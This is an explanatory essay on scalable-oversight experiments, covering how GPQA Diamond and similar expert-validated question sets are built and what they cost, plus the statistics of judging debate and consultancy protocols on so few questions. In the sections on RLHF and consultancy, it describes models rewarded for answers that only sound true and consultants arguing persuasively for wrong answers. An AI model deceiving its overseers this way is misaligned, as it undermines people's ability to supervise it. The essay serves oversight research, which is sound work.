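# Small expert-validated question sets and what they can show about oversight methods

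## How expert validation leaves a small question set

Scalable oversight research looks for ways that people or weaker AI models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers currently steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers and training on the ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF stops working once the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, because training then rewards sounding true. Researchers have proposed several solutions, which they test on questions whose answers they already know. A person or model who could not answer alone picks an answer with help from a stronger model, and the researchers check that answer against a key.

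Testing an oversight method requires hard questions with trustworthy answers. Experts have to supply both, and their time is expensive. They also disagree often enough that many of their questions never reach the final set. The best-known set made this way, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### Sandwiching and the protocols

Researchers call the usual experimental design sandwiching, because the model's ability on some task lies between that of a group of non-experts and that of a group of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues put it into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts come in only at the end, to judge how well the non-experts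 did. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed medical research along with a good deal of nonsense. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if models surpassed the best human specialists, except that the experts can still catch their mistakes.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who want a model to plan a piece of software but lack the expertise to check the plan. It measures success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

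In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in a way that most of the work discussed here shares. They left experts out of the experiment and graded participants' answers to multiple-choice questions against an existing answer key. All the expert work is therefore done before the experiment begins. A researcher can then try one method after another without involving experts again, but can never use more questions than experts have already checked, and any error in the key carries over into the scores.

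The questions must also be too hard for the non-experts, which is difficult to arrange. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks. On each task, one person working without the model scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on reading comprehension) and also beat the model's best result. The researchers dropped both people from the analysis because sandwiching requires non-experts who know less than the model.

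How the non-experts use the model depends on the oversight protocol, a fixed procedure in which a judge gives the final answer with help from stronger models. The judge is either a person or a weaker model.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so a debater does best by being honest. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the procedure with human debaters. The judge saw a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and first assigned each a probability. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns, with the judge revising the probabilities each round and deciding when to stop. The judge received a small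 penalty for every extra round, because an unlimited debate would eventually have revealed all the evidence and removed the knowledge gap the experiment was about.

In consultancy, a single consultant replaces the two debaters, arguing for one answer and replying to the judge's questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues chose this even split partly to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for falsehoods as persuasively as for truths. The even split also gives the judge no reason to favour the consultant's answer before hearing the argument, which makes the results comparable with those of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, since one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

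In direct answering, the baseline, the judge sees the question and the options and answers without help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct answering, and regarded consultancy as a weak comparison for debate because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Direct answering is the more informative comparison, since a judge who does no better with a protocol than without it has gained nothing from the stronger model.

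A cheap way to create a gap between judge and debaters is to hide information from the judge. Michael and colleagues took questions about science fiction stories and let only the debaters read the stories. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with only 45 seconds had not. Almost any careful reader can act as the expert on a short story, so nobody has to hire specialists to check the answers. Kenton and colleagues object that this gap is artificial. Future systems will probably differ from their overseers in knowledge and reasoning as well as in what documents they have seen, and a test of oversight should include those differences. That requires questions that stay hard when judge and debater have the same information. One of the sets Kenton and colleagues used was GPQA, from which they sampled 128 questions and kept only the correct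 answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each.

### How Rein and colleagues built GPQA

David Rein and seven colleagues, including Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman, released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. "Google-proof" means that searching the web is not enough to find the answer. People now know the set mainly as a way to compare new models, but oversight was part of its original purpose. In an interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein said that a major motivation for GPQA was the problem of trusting a model's work on tasks outside one's own expertise.

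Rein described the process in a May 2024 post for NYU's Alignment Research Group, *Can good benchmarks contain mistakes?* A specialist wrote a question in their own field, and a second specialist in that field tried to answer it and commented on it. After one round of revision, a third specialist tried to answer it. Three non-experts also attempted each question, with unrestricted access to the web. They were highly trained people working outside their own field, and they were offered large bonuses for correct answers. On average they spent more than 35 minutes on a question.

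One round of revision does not catch every error. Rein describes a physics question that attributed Kraus operators, a mathematical tool from quantum theory, to a quantum state rather than a quantum channel. The first expert validator liked the question. The second noticed the error and proposed a correction, but the only revision had already taken place, so the wording stayed the same.

Expert and non-expert validation test different things. If a specialist reaches the writer's answer without having seen it, that is evidence that the question has a single correct answer. The failure of capable non-experts with a search engine is evidence that the question is hard because it requires expertise. A sandwiching experiment needs questions that meet both conditions, and GPQA filters for them.

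The filter produces three nested sets, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists their sizes. GPQA Extended contains all 546 questions the team collected, before any filtering. GPQA Main contains the 448 that passed a looser filter, and GPQA Diamond contains the 198 that passed the strictest one. Diamond is a validated subset, meaning the part of a larger collection for which independent validators' answers met a set rule.

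According to Rein, a question could enter Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. A majority of the non-experts, at least two of the three, also had to get it wrong. Descriptions of that rule are often slightly wrong. *USA*, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) all state that both experts had to answer correctly, though *Sanity Checks* correctly reports the non-expert condition.

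The exception for demonstrable mistakes keeps good questions from being dropped because an expert slipped. Rein and his colleagues read all the expert validators' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the writer, the validator later acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. But the exception also means that membership in Diamond depends partly on the team's reading of written explanations, and that expert validators score below 100% on Diamond even though the set is meant to collect questions on which experts agree.

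Only 36% of the collected questions reached Diamond, which is less surprising given that expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time across the whole collection. If the two validators' results on each question had been independent, both would have matched the writer on about 42% of questions (0.65 × 0.65), before excluding any that the non-experts answered correctly. Some of the disagreement comes from faulty questions, and some from differences in what experts know. As Rein notes, two people in the same subfield may know quite different things.

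### What a validated question costs

Rein puts the cost of GPQA at about $120,000, not counting his own salary. That is about $220 for each of the 546 questions collected, or about $606 for each of the 198 in Diamond, because the filter removed nearly two questions for every one it kept.

He breaks the cost down by time, at an average rate of almost $100 an hour. Writing a question takes 30 minutes, each of the two expert validations takes 15, and each of the three non-expert validations takes 20. This adds up to two hours, or a little under $200 per question, which is close to the $220 that the total implies. The figures are rounded, and non-experts actually spent 35 minutes or more on each validation, well above the 20 listed, so the breakdown is best treated as a rough estimate and the total as more reliable. Half of the paid time in the breakdown goes to non-experts. A team that only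 wanted a reliable answer key could skip their validations, but would then have no evidence that the questions were too hard for a non-expert judge.

To obtain 1,000 questions of Diamond quality at the same yield, a team would have to collect about 2,760 and spend about $606,000. At two hours a question, this would take some 5,500 hours of skilled work, or close to three years for one person working full time. These figures don't include any improvement in quality. Rein remarks that experts could easily spend much more time on each question, which would raise the cost to high six figures or even seven.

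*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of getting correct answers from models and from people, gives a much lower price for GPQA Diamond. It estimates that hiring an expert for a single attempt at an existing question costs $58. That figure is $100 an hour multiplied by 35 minutes, the time taken by non-experts, who were slow because they were working outside their field. With the 15 minutes that Rein allows for an expert validation, the price would be $25. On either figure, paying one more expert to check an existing question costs a small fraction of what it takes to produce a new one that passes the filter.

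Rein also found it hard to recruit people with deep expertise, because most of them already have good jobs and are not looking for extra income. Raising the hourly rate may therefore do little to attract more of them, and a team has to appeal to their interest in contributing to the evaluation of AI. The procedure makes the shortage worse because every question needs a writer and two validators who all know the same field well. A narrow specialty with only one willing participant cannot contribute any validated questions.

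The pool will probably shrink further as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 96.3%. GPQA can still be used in oversight experiments if the judge is much weaker than the model helping it. But the original sandwich requires experts to outperform the model, and scores this high leave them little room to do so. Questions that restored the experts' lead would have to come from people with rarer knowledge than GPQA's writers, and would take longer to write and check.

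### Other sets of the same kind

GPQA Diamond is not unusually small for an expert-validated benchmark. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) write that benchmarks with very high-quality labels in specialised domains often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task because they are expensive to construct. One of their examples is CUAD, a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract.

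The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and at the upper end several days. The main part has 295 problems after a June 2026 revision that corrected many errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The same revision removed seven problems from the hardest tier, Tier 4, leaving 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of those are public and Epoch AI normally scores models on the private ones, so a typical Tier 4 result is based on 41 problems.

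*FrontierScience* (2026) shows the same attrition as GPQA. It began with over 500 questions in the style of science olympiads and over 200 research tasks, which experts cut to an open set of 100 questions and 60 tasks. Reviewers read each question together with its answer and explanation, whereas GPQA's validators had to find the answer themselves. An expert who reads a plausible solution may accept it too easily, so the reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

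The large exception is Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released it with 3,000 questions, and it now has 2,500. They got around the recruiting problem by spreading the work over nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions, with co-authorship and a prize pool as rewards. Contributors could submit a question only if leading language models failed to answer it correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers gave final approval. This is a lighter check per question than having two specialists answer independently, and it doesn't test whether non-experts fail. The set is therefore much larger than GPQA Diamond, but researchers who want to use it for sandwiching would still have to establish that human judges cannot answer the questions unaided.

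| Question set | Size | How experts checked it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 43 problems | Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems | Epoch AI |
| FrontierScience, Research | 60 tasks | At least two independent reviews, then a joint one | *FrontierScience* |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | 100 questions | At least one independent review, then a joint one | *FrontierScience* |
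| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | Two specialists answered independently; three non-experts also tried | Rein |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 295 problems | Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems | Epoch AI |
| CUAD | 510 documents | Law students labelled, attorneys reviewed | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions (3,000 at release) | Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback; organisers and experts approved | Phan and colleagues; Artificial Analysis |

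## What the confidence interval on a score measures

In December 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 through GPQA Diamond once. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* lists a score of 71.7% (142 of 198 correct), with a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 65.4% to 78.0%.

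If researchers repeated the measurement many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. That true value depends on whether the repeats use the same 198 questions or new ones.

### The two kinds of noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score on question *i* then has two parts:

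s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the expected score on the question, the average over infinitely many attempts, and ε_i is the difference due to chance on a particular attempt. If a judge gets a question right 80% of the time, x_i is 0.8. A right answer scores 1, so ε_i is +0.2, and a wrong answer scores 0, so ε_i is −0.8.

The variances of the two parts add up, and averaging over n questions divides the total by n:

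variance of the average score = (variance of x + average variance of ε) / n

The variance of x produces question-sampling noise, because another set of similar questions would be somewhat easier or harder. The variance of ε produces answer-sampling noise, because the same judge may answer the same question differently on another run. In a debate experiment, answer-sampling noise also includes differences in what the debaters argue from run to run.

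When each question gets one attempt, scored right or wrong, the two variances always sum to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The standard error is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), which a researcher can compute without knowing how much each kind of noise contributes. The table applies this formula to GPQA Diamond and to each subject within it, using the question counts in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025).

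| Questions | Half-width at 40% accuracy | At 70% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of GPQA Diamond (198) | ±6.8 points | ±6.4 | ±5.0 |
| Chemistry (93) | ±10.0 | ±9.3 | ±7.3 |
| Physics (86) | ±10.4 | ±9.7 | ±7.5 |
| Biology (19) | ±22.0 | ±20.6 | ±16.1 |

A protocol that scores 70% on all of Diamond could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 64% to 76%. A score of 70% on the biology questions alone is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Diamond would need another 594, which would cost about $360,000 at GPQA's cost per validated question.

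Averaging K attempts per question divides the answer-sampling variance by K but does not change the question-sampling variance. Miller works through a case in which the questions' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average variance of ε is 1/6, so answer sampling accounts for two-thirds of the total. With 198 questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points with one attempt per question, 2.2 points with 16, and 2.1 points even with unlimited attempts.

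The share of a score's variance that comes from question sampling differs widely across models and benchmarks. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four open models answer every question in four benchmarks 50 times. Their standard errors imply that question sampling made up about a quarter of the single-run variance for Ministral 8B on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and more than four-fifths for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test.

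Answer-sampling noise can be large on very small sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of each of nine models on mathematics competitions, with only the random seed changing. Scores varied by up to 15 points on a set of 30 questions and up to 13 points on a set of 40.

Miller advises against trying to remove answer-sampling noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. In a true/false version of the example above, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question would then always be right on it, and one that is right 40% of the time would always be wrong. This removes the answer-sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed something similar on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most of the noise came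 from answer sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from question sampling at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

### Where the usual formula fails

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. It also uses the observed score in place of the unknown true accuracy. Both approximations get worse when there are few questions or when the score is close to 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 198 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would mean it is certain to answer every similar question correctly. With one, two or three mistakes, the interval extends past 100%, both for the full set and for the 19 biology questions.

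Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to measure how often such intervals miss the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy they had set. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also fell short of 95%.

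Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that held up at every size they tried. One is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The other is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It includes every true accuracy θ that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that θ itself implies:

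|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Suppose a model gets 190 of 198 questions right, or 96.0%, which is about what Artificial Analysis reports for the best current models. The usual formula gives an interval from 93.2% to 98.7%. The Wilson interval runs from 92.2% to 97.9%. Its endpoints are the true accuracies that would put the observed score 1.96 standard errors away. The standard error would be 1.9 points if the true accuracy were 92.2%, but only 1.0 point if it were 97.9%. The Wilson interval reaches further down than up because there is much more room for the true accuracy to be lower. A perfect score on all 198 questions would give a Wilson interval from 98.1% to 100%.

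For most oversight experiments on Diamond, the correction is small. At a score of 70%, the Wilson interval runs from 63.3% to 76.0% and the usual interval from 63.6% to 76.4%. The 92.5% figure is an average over all possible accuracies, including the extreme ones where the usual formula does worst, and it comes from tests half the size of Diamond. The choice of formula matters more for single subjects. A model that gets 16 of the 19 biology questions right has an interval of 67.8% to 100.6% under the usual formula and 62.4% to 94.5% under Wilson's. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, recommends the Wilson interval for all right-or-wrong scores.

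### Whether the questions are a sample

None of these corrections touches Miller's starting assumption that the questions are a random sample. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Researchers run an oversight experiment to learn about questions outside it, since nobody needs help supervising answers that experts have already checked.
2. The 198 questions could easily have been different ones. Which specialists signed up and which problems occurred to them was partly luck.
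3. Questions differ in difficulty, so a different set would have given a different average.
4. Each question came about independently of the others, so the spread among the observed scores indicates how much the average would change from one set to the next.

If all four are true, the standard error measures how uncertain the score is as an estimate for similar questions in general.

The GPQA questions are not a random sample, because there is no list of all graduate-level science questions to draw from. The GPQA team collected questions written by its recruits and kept the 36% that passed a filter. Other benchmarks have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using material that was easy to get.

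One can defend the interval by defining the population as the questions the same process would produce if the team ran it again with the same recruiting, pay, instructions and filter. Filtering changes which population the score describes, but the questions can still be a random sample of that population because the team applied the filter to each question separately. If the 546 collected questions were independent draws from the questions such specialists write, the 198 that passed are independent draws from those that would pass.

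This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. An interval for GPQA Diamond covers the luck of repeating the GPQA process, but not the difference between GPQA questions and the work people will want to supervise. No formula based on the 198 scores could cover that difference. Even a repeat of the process might differ in ways that the interval leaves out. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that reasoning models in early 2025 scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. If a second round of recruiting reduced physics from 43% of the questions to 33%, such a model's overall score would fall by about 2.5 points with no change in its ability.

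The fourth premise, independence, can also fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questions from the same subject or source may be related. Statisticians call such groups clusters. In reading comprehension tests, for example, several questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for the correlation between questions in the same cluster. This tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and almost doubled it on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

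GPQA questions don't share passages, but a specialist who writes several may reuse a topic or a kind of trap. If each writer contributed four questions and the scores on them had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would rise by 30%, and the interval's half-width at 70% accuracy would grow from 6.4 points to 7.3. Miller's correction for clustering is unreliable on small sets. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of clustered questions, both the ordinary and the corrected intervals fell short of their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters reached it.

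### New questions or the same ones

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on the fixed set of questions, which is sometimes all researchers want to know. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. The score is the same for both, but the uncertainty differs because question-sampling noise affects only the estimate of generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the 198 questions in Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

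*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. The model scores 50% on every run, so there is no uncertainty about its accuracy on those problems. Yet with 198 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points. That figure is the correct uncertainty about how the model would do on new problems, not about its accuracy on these.

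Repeated runs allow a third answer, which comes from pooling all the attempts as if they were independent. With 16 attempts at each of 198 of Miller's evenly spread questions, the standard error is 0.7 points for the same questions and 2.2 points for new ones. Pooling all 3,168 answers gives 0.9, which is too large for the same questions and far too small for new ones. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that in repeated runs of coding problems, such pooled intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set and about half as wide as they should be for new problems.

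Wang's example of a test where only the fixed set of questions matters is a driving theory exam with published questions, which candidates are supposed to learn. Most AI benchmarks are meant to show how a model would do on new questions, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for publishing confidence intervals based on answer-sampling noise alone. Oversight experiments are also about new questions, since a finding that debate helps judges with these 198 questions would be of little use if it didn't extend to others.

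### Epoch AI's check on developers' scores

The opposite mistake is to include question-sampling noise when comparing scores on a fixed set of questions. Epoch AI appears to have done this when it checked whether developers exaggerate their results on GPQA Diamond. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the average from its own runs. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The scores differed by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, and found none of the differences statistically significant. It concluded that most published scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

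The developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. If a developer and Epoch AI also ran the same model in the same way, the model's expected score on each question was the same for both, so only answer-sampling noise could have made their averages differ. The standard error for comparing those averages should therefore exclude question-sampling noise.

Epoch AI doesn't say which kinds of noise its standard errors include. It refers to a 2024 paper, probably Miller's, for the method. The code suggests that they include both variation between questions and variation between repeated runs of the same question. tadamcz's *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)* runs each question 16 times and scores the answers with Inspect's standard multiple-choice scorer. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect by default averages the repeated scores for each question, then computes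 the standard error from the spread of those averages. Much of that spread comes from differences in question difficulty and would remain after any number of runs.

The size of the standard errors is further evidence that they include more than answer-sampling noise. With 16 runs, answer-sampling noise alone cannot produce a standard error larger than a quarter of the single-run figure. For these eight models, that limit is between 0.6 and 0.9 points, far below the 2.0 to 3.2 that Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI says it runs most, but not all, models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. The standard errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match the formula for a single run, so it may have run those three only once. Even so, a single-run standard error also contains both kinds of noise.

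The largest difference was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67.0%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Epoch AI's test would have flagged only a difference of more than 5.5 points. If Epoch AI's score came from 16 runs, its standard error implies answer-sampling noise of about 1.9 points for a single run and 0.5 for the average of 16. Had Meta also averaged 16 runs, any difference above 1.3 points would have been significant, including the observed difference of 2.8 points. Had Meta run the model once, the threshold would have been 3.8 points, and the observed difference would not have been significant. So whether the two scores agree depends on how many runs Meta used, which the comparison doesn't report.

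Epoch AI's test also ignores the noise in the developers' own scores, which is an error in the other direction. In the Maverick example this doesn't offset the question-sampling noise, because the 3.8-point threshold already allows for a noisy single run by Meta. The eight results as a group also suggest that the test is too lenient. If every developer had reported honestly and the standard errors were the right size, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lowest is 0.317, and under those conditions the chance of all eight being at least that high is about 5%.

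A significant difference would not have shown that a developer cheated, because different evaluation settings could also produce one. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the eight models, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. That gap is significant even with the overly wide standard error, and Epoch AI attributes it to differences in settings such as the prompt and the temperature.

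## How large a difference between two protocols must be to show

Suppose a judge gets 139 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right (70.2%) when answering directly and 149 right (75.3%) after watching debates, a gain of ten questions, or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals run from 63.8% to 76.6% for direct answering and from 69.2% to 81.3% for debate. They overlap by more than 7 points, so a reader could easily conclude that the gain is noise.

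Checking whether the two intervals overlap is the wrong test, partly because it is too strict. The intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than the sum of their half-widths, here 12.4 points. Chance alone rarely produces such a gap, because one score would have to fall far above its true value while the other fell far below. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.5 points. The interval for the difference then runs from −3.7 to +13.8 points, and a gain of 8.8 points would have been significant.

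The errors are not independent, however, because both protocols faced the same questions, and a question that is hard under one is usually hard under the other. If the GPQA team happened to collect an unusually hard set, both scores would fall and the difference between them would barely change. In Wang's example, one candidate scores 50% on this year's school exam and another scored 60% on last year's, which may have been easier. The same gap would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both had sat the same exam.

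According to Miller, comparing the protocols question by question lowers the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two protocols' expected scores on a question. The covariance is positive whenever the protocols broadly agree on which questions are easy, so the comparison becomes more precise without requiring more questions.

### Counting the questions on which the protocols differ

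When each question gets one right-or-wrong answer per protocol, the paired analysis needs only two counts. Let b be the number of questions that only debate gets right, and c the number that only direct answering gets right. These are the discordant questions. Score each question +1 if only debate is right, −1 if only direct answering is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the paired difference:

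difference = (b − c)/n

Every discordant question has a squared score of 1 and every other question has 0, so the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

From the totals of 139 and 149, we can work out that b − c is 10, but not how large b and c are. The table shows two possibilities, with the unpaired calculation for comparison.

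| Only debate right (b) | Only direct answering right (c) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 3.2 points | −1.2 to +11.3 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 points | +0.7 to +9.4 |
| Unpaired calculation | | 4.5 points | −3.7 to +13.8 |

The two rows have identical scores, but the gain is significant only in the second. In the first row, debate won 25 questions and lost 15, so most of its wins only offset losses, and slightly worse luck could have erased the remaining gain of 10. The rows also suggest different things about debate, because in the first the judge lost 15 correct answers after watching a debate, three times as many as in the second.

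A reader who sees only the two accuracies cannot tell these cases apart and has to use the unpaired interval. Miller therefore recommends that researchers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Here the correlation alone would be enough, because a reader can use it to calculate the paired standard error from the separate ones. The correlation is about 0.50 in the first row and 0.75 in the second.

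### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947), the standard significance test for such data, uses only the discordant questions. If the two protocols are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With 40 discordant questions, this probability is 15.4% for a split of 25 to 15. With 20 discordant questions, it is 4.1% for a split of 15 to 5, just under the usual 5% threshold.

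As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, questions that both protocols get right or both get wrong carry no information about which protocol is better. A comparison on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond may therefore depend on only 20 or 40 questions that one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong. For the exact test to show significance at the 5% level, there must be at least six such questions, all favouring the same protocol. With only five, equally good protocols would still produce a result that one-sided 6.3% of the time. A difference of less than 3 points on GPQA Diamond can therefore never be significant.

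The exact test is stricter than it needs to be, which reduces its power. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of different versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, although the test nominally allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%.

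One of their examples is close in size to GPQA Diamond. Of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, 16 reached a complete response after an additional treatment and 6 lost theirs, again a net gain of ten. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. In the debate example, both versions of the test lead to the same conclusions, with mid-p values of 0.117 for the 25–15 split and 0.027 for the 15–5 split.

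Wang shows that the bootstrap, the variance formula above and McNemar's test (under its older name, the sign test) give nearly the same answer when there are many discordant questions. The approximations get worse when there are few discordant questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets, normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, including in paired comparisons. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the correlation between the two sets of answers. On Diamond, researchers who only need to know whether a difference is significant can use the mid-p test, which is simpler.

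### Power and the minimum detectable difference

An experiment's power is the probability that it will find a difference that really exists, and researchers can estimate it before running the experiment. By convention, power should be at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers in language processing had largely ignored power.

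To reach significance at the 5% level, an observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes half of the observed differences below the threshold, so the power is only 50%. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of the observed differences to clear it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.80 standard errors. If d is the share of questions that are discordant, this is approximately:

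minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

The table applies this formula to 100 questions, GPQA Diamond (198), GPQA Main (448) and a hypothetical set of 1,000.

| Questions | 5% discordant | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 8.9 points | 12.5 | 15.3 | 17.7 |
| 198 | 4.5 points | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| 448 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

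One cell has no value because the formula gives 6.3 points there, and two protocols that differ on 5% of the questions cannot differ by more than 5 points in accuracy. The neighbouring values are rough, since differences that large occur only if nearly all the discordant questions favour the same protocol.

In the example with 25 and 15 discordant questions, d is 20%. At that rate, the smallest gain an experiment on Diamond can reliably detect is about 9 points. If debate truly adds 5 points, the experiment has only about a 35% chance of detecting the gain. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 630 questions. That is about 430 more than Diamond has, and adding them would cost roughly $260,000 at GPQA's cost per validated question. For a gain of 3 points, an 80% chance of detection would take more than 1,700 questions.

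How small a difference an experiment can detect depends on both the number of questions and how many of them one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* compares several ways of helping a model answer questions about long videos. Adding extra evidence to the model's input changed whether the answer was correct on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. Changing the selection of video frames did so on many more. A gain of 3.0 points from added evidence was therefore stronger evidence of a real difference than a gain of 3.5 points from frame selection on the same number of questions.

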